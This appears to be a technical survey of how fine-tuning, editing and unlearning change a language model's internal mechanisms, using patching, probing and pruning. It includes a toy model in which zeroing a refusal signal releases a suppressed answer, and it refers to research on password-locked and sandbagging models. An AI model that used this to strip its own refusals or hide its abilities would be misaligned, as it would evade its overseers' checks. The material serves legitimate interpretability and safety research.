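# Fine-tuning, knowledge editing and unlearning as changes to a model's mechanisms

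## What does it mean to change a mechanism inside a trained model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing. Before releasing it, they usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests (safety fine-tuning). Sometimes they also correct a single fact (knowledge editing) or try to remove a whole body of knowledge (unlearning). All three methods change the numbers that determine how the network computes, but developers judge them mostly by what the model writes afterwards.

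That evidence leaves open whether a model that no longer explains how to make a poison has lost the knowledge, or has kept it and gained a new piece of computation that blocks the answer. The user sees a refusal either way. To tell the two cases apart, we need terms for the parts of a network and for causes.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

*Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same whatever text the model is processing. *Activations* are the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with the input.

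Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It also has an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something and adds it on, and the running total is the *residual stream*, a way of looking at transformers that later work usually credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For a common type of transformer, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write a layer as two additions:

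z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Here z is the residual stream as it enters the layer, z″ is the stream as it leaves, and Norm rescales the vector to keep its size in bounds. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Because blocks add their outputs together, a later block can cancel an earlier block's contribution by adding roughly its opposite, while the earlier block still computes exactly what it did before. Something similar happens in ordinary factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that late MLP blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score of the token the model was about to choose.

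### Fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. In *supervised* fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an answer the developers want, and training raises the probability of that answer. In *preference-based* fine-tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training shifts probability towards the better one. Some preference methods first train a separate model to predict these judgements and use its score as a reward, while others train on the pairs directly. Safety fine-tuning often combines the two kinds and includes refusals among the desired answers. Neither kind specifies where in the network to make the change. The training signal depends on the model's outputs, and training adjusts whichever weights help produce the desired ones.

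LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits how the weights can change and can be used for any of these goals. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 16,384 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,048,576 in the full matrix. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, trained LoRA updates with between 0.4 and 4.7 million adjustable numbers on Pythia-410M, an open model with about 410 million weights. At their best settings, the updates matched almost the entire gain in answer likelihood that unrestricted fine-tuning had produced on a multiple-choice test. On grade-school mathematics, their gain was 12 to 13 percent smaller than that of unrestricted fine-tuning.

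Knowledge editing has a much narrower target. A typical item in Counterfact, a dataset for evaluating editing, has a subject (Honus Wagner), a relation (the sport he played professionally), the true answer (baseball) and a false answer that would also fit the sentence. A successful edit makes the model give the new answer, even when the question is reworded, without changing its answers about other athletes. Many editing methods first look for where the model seems to store the fact, then make a small change to the weights near it.

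Unlearning uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. Training makes the model worse on the first while trying to preserve its performance on the second. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeds once the model's behaviour changes, but a developer who says a model has unlearned something is claiming that the knowledge is gone. Poor performance on the forget collection is weak evidence for that claim.

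### The forward pass as a causal model

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It has the form of a *structural causal model*, that is, a set of variables each computed from others by its own equation. McGrath and colleagues spell out the correspondence: the input text plays the part of the external conditions, and the activations and outputs are the variables that follow from it. In a small network with two hidden layers the whole model is three lines, as Asiaee (2026) shows in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*:

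H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The weights are part of the functions, so they are not listed among the variables. In an ordinary layer, f multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Changing the weights therefore changes the equations, whereas a new prompt changes the values of H₁, H₂ and Y and leaves the equations the same. A *mechanism* is the equation, or group of equations, that computes one variable from its inputs.

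This use of causal language is modest. McGrath and colleagues do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) likewise treats the model as a description of a computation, with no claim about causes in the outside world. A causal description of single activations can hardly be wrong, since it restates the program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. Researchers can also measure and set every variable exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But millions of these low-level facts explain little to a human reader.

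Researchers group activations into a few larger variables with names like "the refusal signal" and write equations for those variables. This description can fail because it assumes, among other things, that one of these equations can change while the others stay the same. Researchers have to check that assumption for each model and each update.

### Hard interventions and mechanism changes

In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example. A person's income depends on education, parents' income and other factors. If an experimenter assigned incomes at random, education would no longer affect them. If the experimenter instead added $10,000 a year to whatever each person earns, income would still depend on education, but by a different equation.

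Assigning the income is a *hard intervention*, which fixes a variable at a chosen value regardless of its usual inputs. Adding the $10,000 is a *mechanism change*, or soft intervention, which replaces the equation that computes the variable. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as the special case of a mechanism change in which the new equation is a constant. Tian and Pearl (2013) take the same view in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, which dates from 2001. Some authors instead treat hard and soft interventions as separate. Unlike a hard intervention, most mechanism changes leave the variable responding to its inputs, but in a different way.

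Tian and Pearl also prove that changing the mechanism at one variable can alter only that variable and those that depend on it, directly or through other variables. If an update has changed only the refusal mechanism, then a signal that the network computes without any input from refusal should look the same before and after.

Training introduces a complication, because an update such as LoRA's adds to the old weights, so the new equation depends on the old one. Geiger and colleagues have a separate, more general category for rules that turn an old mechanism into a new one. Suppose a variable Y is true when X is above 5. Replacing its equation with "Y is true when X is at most 5" has the same result whether it is done once or twice. Applying the rule "negate whatever the present equation gives" produces the same new equation the first time, but applying it again restores the original. The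 distinction matters when someone adds the same LoRA update to a different starting model, because the resulting mechanism may be quite different. It makes no difference for a single finished update, because the equations before and after are both there to compare.

### Activation patching and weight updates

The simplest hard intervention on a network sets an activation to zero. But zero may be a value that the activation never takes in normal use, and the rest of the network may respond oddly to it. *Activation patching* avoids this by copying in a value from another real run. A researcher might run the model on a "clean" prompt about Honus Wagner and on a "corrupted" one about some footballer, then repeat the corrupted run with one layer's activations copied from the clean run. If the score for "baseball" rises, that layer carries something relevant to the answer. The usual measure is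 the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In causal terms, a patch is a hard intervention whose value comes from a different input. Patching also works across models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) copied activations between a base model and its fine-tuned versions to see how fine-tuning had improved the tracking of entities in a text. The group of components that tracked entities in the base model was still there after fine-tuning and worked in the same way. They studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and left open whether the pattern is typical.

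Asiaee used cross-model patching on Pythia-410M, giving the base and fine-tuned models the same input. After fine-tuning on the multiple-choice test, copying the activations of just 5 of 408 components into the base model recovered 93 percent of the gain in answer likelihood. On grade-school mathematics, the best 5 recovered only 34 percent. The 93 percent figure is weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems, because about 89 percent of the gain on the multiple-choice test came from the model learning to stop after its answer, and its accuracy stayed around chance. Patching locates the components that affect the score, and the score may not measure the ability a researcher wants to study.

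The changes recovered by patching components one at a time also need not sum to the total change. Asiaee gives the example of a chain in which u determines v and v determines the output. Patching either u or v alone recovers the whole change, so the two recoveries sum to twice the actual change.

A weight update is a change to a model's mechanisms, and researchers can test weights by copying them from one model to another, much as they do with activations. Sun and colleagues did this with models before and after training on instruction following. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it, then measured how far each copied component moved the base model towards that direction. Copying weights and copying activations can identify different components, because a copied activation includes the effects of earlier parts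 of the fine-tuned model, whereas copied weights act on the base model's own inputs. A component can therefore score high on activation patching merely because it passes on a change made earlier in the model. Sun and colleagues found that the most promising candidates for where training had introduced the ability were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed the signal.

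A hard intervention that fixes a hidden unit at a constant value c can be turned into a permanent change of weights. One can delete the unit and add c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* proves that the resulting network computes the same output for every input as the network with the unit fixed at c. Fixing a unit at a single constant can seldom reproduce a change of mechanism, because an ordinary mechanism change gives different values for different inputs.

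A small effect on the output after a hard intervention is poor evidence that the disabled component did nothing, because the rest of the network reacts to the intervention. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before and partly compensated. Only the disabled layer's equation had changed, and the later layer contributed more because it received different inputs.

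### A model with four variables

A toy model shows why this matters for safety training. Let T be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not. Let K be the answer signal, which is how strongly the model's knowledge pushes it towards answering. Let R = wT be the refusal signal, where w is a weight, and let Y = K − R. The model answers when Y is above 0 and refuses otherwise.

The original model has K = 2 and w = 0, so Y is always 2 and the model answers everything. A developer wants it to refuse harmful requests, and training could achieve this in at least two ways.

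Training could set w = 3. A harmful request then gives R = 3 and Y = 2 − 3 = −1, a refusal. The answer signal is still produced as before, with K = 2, but the refusal signal outweighs it. This is the added-refusal model. Training could also leave w at 0 and change the equation for the answer signal to K = 2 − 3T. A harmful request then gives K = −1 and again Y = −1, this time because the answer signal has changed. This is the altered-answer model.

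T has only two possible values, and the two models agree on Y for both, so we can't distinguish them with any prompt, but we can with a hard intervention. If we fix R at 0 and send a harmful request, the added-refusal model gives Y = 2 and answers, while the altered-answer model gives Y = −1 and still refuses. Fixing K at 2 instead reverses the results.

| Model | K | R | Y, harmless request | Y, harmful request | Y, harmful, R fixed at 0 | Y, harmful, K fixed at 2 |
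|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Added refusal | 2 | 3T | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Altered answer | 2 − 3T | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 2 − 1.5T | 1.5T | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a mixed model because training can weaken the answer signal and add refusal at the same time. This model does a little of each, and its outputs match those of the other two changed models. With R fixed at 0, it answers, but only by a small margin. Real updates may well look more like this row than like the two clean cases, and then the ability is partly removed and partly hidden.

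Activation patching leads to the same conclusions. In the added-refusal model, copying R from a harmless request into a harmful one sets R to 0 and restores the answer. Copying R = 3 from the added-refusal model into the original model changes Y from 2 to −1, a recovery of 1. Copying R from the altered-answer model has no effect because R is 0 in both models, so one has to copy K instead.

### From the toy model to real ones

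The toy model's variables and equations are given, but for a real network we first have to ask whether such a causal description fits at all. *Specialist Mediators* shows that if fine-tuning changed the equations of only certain components, then patching the outputs of all those components reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly on every input. Asiaee adds that this result rarely applies exactly, because unrestricted fine-tuning changes every weight. We therefore have to measure how good the approximation is.

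If the description does fit, researchers still need to check whether the old ability survives underneath. In the added-refusal model they can look at K directly, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which activations make up K, and a signal that seems to be missing may have moved somewhere else. Researchers therefore also use relearning tests, which retrain the changed model briefly and compare how fast the ability returns with how fast a suitable control learns it.

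The remaining question, and the one developers care about most, is whether measurements of this kind can predict which safety training will fail. The added-refusal model's answer signal is intact, but without further assumptions the toy model does not show that this makes it more fragile than the altered-answer model. Changing one coefficient back to 0 undoes the training in either model, from 3 in the added-refusal model and from −3 in the altered-answer model. An intact K means that interfering with R would release the answer, but it does not show how much retraining that would take or whether an ordinary user could do it with a prompt. A measurement inside the model can be called a warning sign only after someone has compared it with what later happened to the model.

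## When does a weight update count as an intervention on one mechanism?

In the four-variable toy model, the developer changed only one equation. Real fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, and we can always write the result as a new set of equations. "Fine-tuning changed the model's mechanisms" is therefore true of every update, even one that scrambles the network. We can make the claim informative by ruling something out, for instance by naming a few variables whose equations changed and predicting that the rest work as before.

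### Replacing an equation or transforming it

Geiger and colleagues use *interventional* to mean any rule that takes a variable's old equation and returns a new one. A soft intervention is the special case in which the new equation doesn't depend on the old one.

A finished LoRA update is a soft intervention that changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + BA. The instruction "add BA" is an interventional, meaning that its result depends on the layer it is applied to. Applying it twice gives W + 2BA, and applying it to another model's matrix V gives V + BA, a layer that nobody trained. Training also depends on the old equations, since each step computes its adjustment from the current weights.

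The general notion of an interventional is too permissive to be informative on its own. Geiger and colleagues point out that interventionals on all the variables include every function from one causal model to another with the same variables. They single out the well-behaved operations by two properties of hard interventions: operations on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable overrides the first. Soft interventions on single variables have both properties, but interventionals often lack the second, as "add BA" does.

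Some interventionals do qualify. One of their examples is a rule that sets a single digit of an integer and lets the old equation supply the other digits. Although it uses the old equation, the rule behaves like a hard intervention on a smaller variable, the digit. Interventions on language models probably have to work similarly, because a concept often corresponds to a direction across many neurons. An update could change a layer's output along one direction and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

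### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Two ideas from research on causality would make "one mechanism changed" a substantial claim. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, state them both. The principle of *independent causal mechanisms* holds that a change in one mechanism has no effect on the others and gives no information about them. The *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis holds that when circumstances change, only a few mechanisms change. Their formal condition is milder than that. If a system has d mechanisms and I is the set that changed, it requires only

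0 < |I| < d

To see why sparsity helps, suppose that hours of study affect exam scores and a school introduces a harder exam. The mechanism from hours to scores changes, while the distribution of hours stays the same. Someone who thinks that scores affect hours must describe this as two changes, one in the distribution of scores and one in the distribution of hours given a score. Perry and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the wrong causal direction always requires two changes with two variables, so the description with a single change has the right direction. If study habits change as well, both descriptions need two changes, and comparing them no longer identifies the direction.

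In a neural network, researchers already know the arrows but have to choose the variables, and that choice can determine whether an update looks sparse. In the mixed model from earlier, training changed two equations: the answer signal went from K = 2 to K = 2 − 1.5T, and the refusal signal went from R = 0 to R = 1.5T. If we describe the same network by the sum K + R and the difference K − R, only one equation changes. The sum stays at 2, while the difference goes from 2 to 2 − 3T. In the added-refusal model, one equation changes in the original variables and two change in the new ones.

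Training doesn't guarantee independence either. One error signal adjusts all the weights together, and it favours combinations that work, whether or not the parts would work separately.

### One network, many causal models

*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a small causal model faithfully summarises a large one. A researcher chooses a small model, such as the one with K and R, and a map from the network's activations to its variables. The summary is faithful if changing a variable in the small model and changing the matching activations in the network lead to the same answer. Researchers usually test this by copying in the matching activations from a run on another input and measuring how often the network's output agrees with the small model's prediction. This rate is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

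Recent work mostly restricts the map to linear functions, which look for each variable along straight directions in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped the restriction and proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
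- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some setting that produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In the experiments, even the last assumption proved unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model must name the one who receives something. With flexible maps, Pythia models with random, untrained weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

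The theorem does not guarantee that the perfect map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. This makes the result somewhat less worrying, but they scored the untrained models on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough protection.

The added-refusal and altered-answer models give the same outputs. A researcher who could choose any map for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model could probably make either explanation fit. A claim about a weight update therefore needs one simple map, fixed in advance, that applies to both the base and fine-tuned models.

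A sparse autoencoder is a popular candidate. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied a dictionary trained on the base model to four versions of Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on one task. During training, the features drifted steadily away from their original values while the raw activations stayed stable. The drift alone does not show whether the model's concepts changed or the old dictionary stopped fitting.

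Applying the dictionary only to the fine-tuned model doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss features that fine-tuning weakened. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), eight of the 20 features that shifted most had become weaker, and none of those eight were among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features.

Attention heads and MLP blocks are safer variables in one respect, because the architecture defines them identically before and after training. Researchers can test claims about them even though they may not match any human concept.

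### Dense changes in the weights

If each head and each MLP block counts as a mechanism, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, taken literally, fails for most updates. Even training that leaves most weights unchanged alters nearly every part of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights, but these were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. The update to almost every matrix also had nearly full rank, unlike a LoRA update, which is low-rank.

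Many of these changes may have no effect on the behaviour in question, so a better count would include only those that do. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Asiaee built a small transformer with 16 heads and fine-tuned only three of them. In the hardest version of the test, Asiaee also copied the fine-tuned heads into three decoy heads and scaled the decoys' outputs down to a twentieth. The decoys' activations changed a great deal but had very little effect on the model's output. Picking the three heads whose activations had changed most gave an average overlap of 0.48 with the true set, where 1 is a perfect match. Picking heads by the effect of patching them gave 0.80. In Pythia-1.4B, copying the three components with the largest activation changes into the base model moved its score in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, and 80 percent as far.

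### Finding the components that carry a change

*Specialist Mediators* is the most direct attempt to count the changes that matter. Its exact result covers the ideal case in which fine-tuning changed only a set C of components. In that case, patching the fine-tuned values of all the components in C into the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model's output on every input. The proof is by induction, following the order of computation. Each component in C has its fine-tuned value because of the patch. Each component outside C has the same equation in both models and receives fine-tuned inputs from the components before it, so it also produces its fine-tuned value.

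To recover the whole gain from fine-tuning, a patch has to come after everything that changed. In a linear causal model with 20 variables, patching the five that Asiaee had altered recovered the whole gain. In the small transformer, the best patch of three heads recovered 71 percent of the gain, because it came before the matrix that each head's output passes through next, and fine-tuning had changed that matrix too.

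When fine-tuning changes everything a little, a patch on a small set S recovers only part of the gain:

recovery(S) = Σ gₘ · Δₘ + remainder, summed over the components m in S

Here Δₘ is the change in component m's activation and gₘ is the score's sensitivity to it. The remainder is at most half the score's maximum curvature along the path of the change, times the squared size of the whole change. The sensitivities depend on which other components are patched, which explains the double counting in the chain from u to v to the output. Both u and v have a sensitivity of 1 when patched alone. When they are patched together, the value copied into v overwrites whatever u would have sent through it, so u's sensitivity drops to 0 and the pair recovers the change once. Components that do not feed into one another cannot cause this double counting. Asiaee therefore used single-component scores only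 to rank candidates, then patched the top-ranked sets and measured their recovery directly.

The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from each of three tests: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe). The score was the likelihood of the reference answer followed by an end marker. The table gives the percentage of the gain that each patch recovered in the base model, and the share of the gain that came from the end marker.

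| Test | Top 3 components | Top 5 | Top 16 | All 384 heads | All 24 MLP blocks | Gain from end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 34% | 69% | 74% | −161% | 6% |
| MMLU | 74% | 93% | 98% | 94% | 75% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 92% | 103% | 102% | 103% | 104% | 62% |

Figures above 100 percent mean that the patched hybrid scored slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Five components out of 408 recovered more than 90 percent of the gain on two tests, and a single run with Pythia-1.4B on PubMedQA gave a similar 94 percent. This is limited evidence for sparse shifts, because the five components mostly carry answer format, stopping and a bias towards one label. As on the multiple-choice test, most of the gain on PubMedQA came from learning to stop. The fine-tuned PubMedQA model also answered "yes" to 99.7 percent of the test questions, and its accuracy was no better than always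 giving the most common answer. On GSM8K, where nearly all the gain lay in the text of the worked solutions, 16 components recovered only about two thirds of it. Accuracy there rose only from 2.0 to 3.5 percent, so none of the three tests shows where a substantial new skill is located.

The column for MLP blocks is evidence against independence. On GSM8K, copying the outputs of all 24 MLP blocks made the base model worse by 1.6 times the gain from fine-tuning. Copying the heads and MLP blocks together recovered the full gain. The new MLP outputs apparently help only when combined with the new attention outputs.

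The location of a change can also vary between training runs. On GSM8K, the top eight components from runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.78, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. On MMLU the overlap was only 0.21, although each run also used a different sample of questions for the ranking, which may explain some of the difference.

### From patching to training

If a few components carry a change, training only those components might seem enough to produce it. Asiaee proves a bound that separates the two questions:

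loss(local update) ≤ loss(fine-tuned model) + L(δ + ε)

The patching gap δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fine-tuned model. The trainability gap ε is the average distance between the outputs of the locally updated model and the patched model. L limits how fast the loss can grow as outputs move apart, and equals √2 for the usual training loss. The proof adds the two gaps to bound the distance between the locally updated model and the fine-tuned model. A good patch makes δ small but doesn't show whether ε is small, because patching inserts activations while the model runs, whereas a locally updated model has to produce them from its own weights.

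Asiaee did not measure either gap but tested the practical question with 405 LoRA adapters on Pythia-410M. Within each comparison, the adapters had the same number of trainable weights and differed in which of the 24 transformer blocks they could change. On GSM8K, adapters on the blocks patching selected had the highest average loss of the five placements, at 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random blocks and 1.227 for a thinner adapter across all 24 blocks. On MMLU and PubMedQA, the patching-based choice had the lowest average loss, but by less than the variation between seeds. With only one to three blocks to train, patching had no reliable advantage over a random choice.

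The comparison slightly disadvantages patching because Asiaee chose the blocks by the scores of their attention heads, although MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. A choice based on the full ranking might do better. Still, the locations that explained a change did not reliably indicate where to train, and earlier work on knowledge editing found a similar mismatch with causal tracing.

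### Copying weights instead of activations

Copying a component's weights into the base model, or weight patching, is closer to a literal intervention on one mechanism, because it installs the new equation itself. Sun and colleagues score a component c by

effect(c) = (F(base with c's new weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

where F measures how closely the residual stream points in the direction that marks an instruction. For an attention head they copy two of its weight matrices. For a single MLP neuron they copy all its incoming and outgoing weights.

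Patching weights one component at a time also misses changes that depend on one another. Suppose a model has components u and v, where v is the output, and both are always 0 before training. Training makes u equal to an input T and v equal to u. Copying v's activation from the trained model into the original recovers the whole change. Copying only u's weights leaves the output at 0 because the old v is 0 whatever the value of u, and copying only v's weights does the same because the old u is always 0. Recovering the change through weights requires copying both sets together.

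Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such cooperation is common. When the task was to answer in capital letters, disabling a few of the heads that ranked highest in activation patching badly damaged the tuned Llama model, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. The early-layer neurons identified by weight patching did better on both tests. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small group of them made it collapse abruptly.

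The two rankings were connected but had limited overlap. When Sun and colleagues traced backwards from the top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, an average of about 35 percent of the neurons they reached, across heads and tasks, matched those from weight patching. The neurons also differed from task to task. Restoring the top 2,000 for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, so "following instructions" looks more like several related changes than a single one.

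Sun and colleagues' results call for some caution because the researchers kept only the six tasks for which they could extract a reliable instruction direction. They also screened neurons with a gradient approximation, since testing every neuron exactly would have taken too long. For the top 1,000 neurons, the approximation agreed with exact patching 80 percent of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model but only 49 percent in a 13-billion-parameter one.

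### Features that share neurons

Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share neurons and their directions overlap. This is *superposition*. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study it with the principle of independent mechanisms in mind. In their linear model, features with strengths Z and directions D (the columns of a matrix, each of length 1) produce the activation X = DZ. Reading the features back gives

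Ẑ = DᵀX = DᵀDZ

If no two directions overlapped, DᵀD would be the identity matrix and the reading of each feature would equal its original value. If two directions have an inner product of 0.3, raising one feature by 1 also raises the reading of the other by 0.3. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average error in the output after such a change. The part of the bound due to the intervention grows with the square of the intervention's size and with the average squared overlap between features.

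They then tried to reduce the overlap in Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features halfway through the network, penalised overlap between its directions, and retrained the model around it. Accuracy on GSM8K did not drop. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" in a word problem with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct answer, 624. These swaps became more isolated as the penalty increased.

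The features overlapped most without the penalty. So in an ordinary model, an update that changes one feature's equation will also disturb the readings of overlapping features, even if their equations stay the same. How much this matters depends on how much the particular features overlap, which researchers can measure.

### Self-repair

Self-repair seems to be a worse problem, because it is hard to call components independent if they change their behaviour whenever another one changes. In the middle layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing an attention layer lowered the answer's score, but later components made up for about 70 percent of the drop.

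But the later components keep their equations and only receive different inputs, which leaves open how they respond. A later component may react like a switch, staying idle until it detects damage, or it may always have responded in proportion to the disabled signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons in steps, from λ = 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later unit supported the correct verdict:

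E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 later units, and it was negative in 52 of those 68. Units with a negative slope oppose the verdict more strongly as the main signal grows and less when it disappears, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the results at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. The response levels off beyond a full reversal, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only up to that point.

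Earlier work had described some units as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one such attention head in GPT-2 small contributes +0.07 to the correct name in the indirect object task, and +0.21 once the main heads are removed. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on that task fit their straight-line law. The input that triggers a backup can also reach it indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cut only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups, and the backups did not compensate as they had after full removal.

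So self-repair is compatible with separate equations, but fine-tuning may strengthen it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one attention head increased while the model trained on the indirect object task, though this result is early and covers only that head.

### How well the assumptions hold

A forward pass is exactly a structural causal model, and a finished update is exactly a soft intervention on it. Whether the update intervenes on *one* mechanism depends on the behaviour and on the chosen variables. The assumption of sparse shifts, that an update changes only a few mechanisms, is a fair approximation when a model learns when to stop and which format to use, but a poor one when it learns the text of mathematical solutions. The assumption that mechanisms are independent holds less well. Researchers can replace one component's equation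 at a time, but the new equations often work only together, and disturbing one feature also disturbs the features that overlap with it.

To show that safety training acted on a single refusal mechanism, a researcher would have to choose the variables before looking at the update and use the same ones for the base and safety-trained models. Patching that mechanism should recover nearly all the change in refusals, on a score that measures refusal and not just answer style. Copying its weights into the base model should also produce refusals, and signals that do not depend on refusal should not change. Asiaee, and Sun and colleagues, each did part of this, for question answering and for instruction following, but neither applied it to refusals.

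## How can a hidden ability be told from a deleted one?

Researchers can't check a real network for an intact answer signal as they can in the toy model, so they use four less direct tests. They read information from the activations, copy in activations from another run, delete parts of the network, or retrain it and measure how quickly the ability returns. The results can conflict, partly because researchers mean different things when they say a model has an ability.

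In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it answers well on typical inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. For a translation task, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

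Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, look inside the model instead. They split an input into a part that names the task and a part x that holds the data. A model has the capability f if, for every input that names this task, some layer l satisfies

linear readout of layer l = f(x)

A model that computes the right answer halfway through and then outputs something else still has the capability by this definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a third standard, that restoring a fully removed ability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. If no prompt or probe brings out an ability but ten training examples restore it, the ability is absent by the first two standards and present by the third.

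### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations of a frozen model. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. In the original toy model, a probe could easily read whether a request was harmful, although that variable had no effect on the output.

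A probe can also succeed because of something else the model learned. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates, their accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, about the same as with shuffled audio. Yet probes on their early layers identified German speech sounds better than probes on models trained only on French. Models switched from English to French showed some of the same advantage, so part of the advantage came from features that English and German share. Only the extra accuracy of the German-to-French models over the English-to-French ones is evidence that they kept something of German.

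A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly, or in a layer or at a token position that nobody probed.

### Patching

If copying an activation into the changed model restores the ability, the rest of the network can still turn that activation into a correct answer. How strongly this suggests a hidden ability depends on where the activation came from. In the added-refusal model, copying R from a harmless request lets through an answer signal that the model still computes. Copying K = 2 from the original model into the altered-answer model also restores the answer, but the patch supplies the information that may have been deleted. Patching is better evidence of a hidden ability when the copied activation could not contain the answer, for instance because the same vector works for many different questions.

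Another problem is that editing along a direction can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction, a point that *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) takes from earlier work. A comparison with random directions can rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it can't show that the model normally uses the chosen direction. A patch may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or because later components compensated for the change.

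### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights or neurons by setting them to zero. It has an advantage over patching because it brings in no activations from elsewhere, so a restored ability must come almost entirely from what was left. Jain and colleagues chose what to delete with a first-order estimate. If θ is a weight and g is the gradient of the old task's loss with respect to it, then

change in loss from deleting θ ≈ −θg

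The removed neurons were those with the largest values of θg, whose deletion should help the old task most. Selecting them uses the old task's correct answers. A choice of 10 neurons out of 1,000 can convey at most about 78 bits of information, which is very little for installing a skill but might be enough to bias a model towards a common answer.

In the toy model, deleting one coefficient restores the answer in both the added-refusal and the altered-answer versions. Restoring an answer this way therefore shows that training added something removable, but not that the model was still producing the old signal. If the attempt fails, the change may just have been spread over too many weights to remove.

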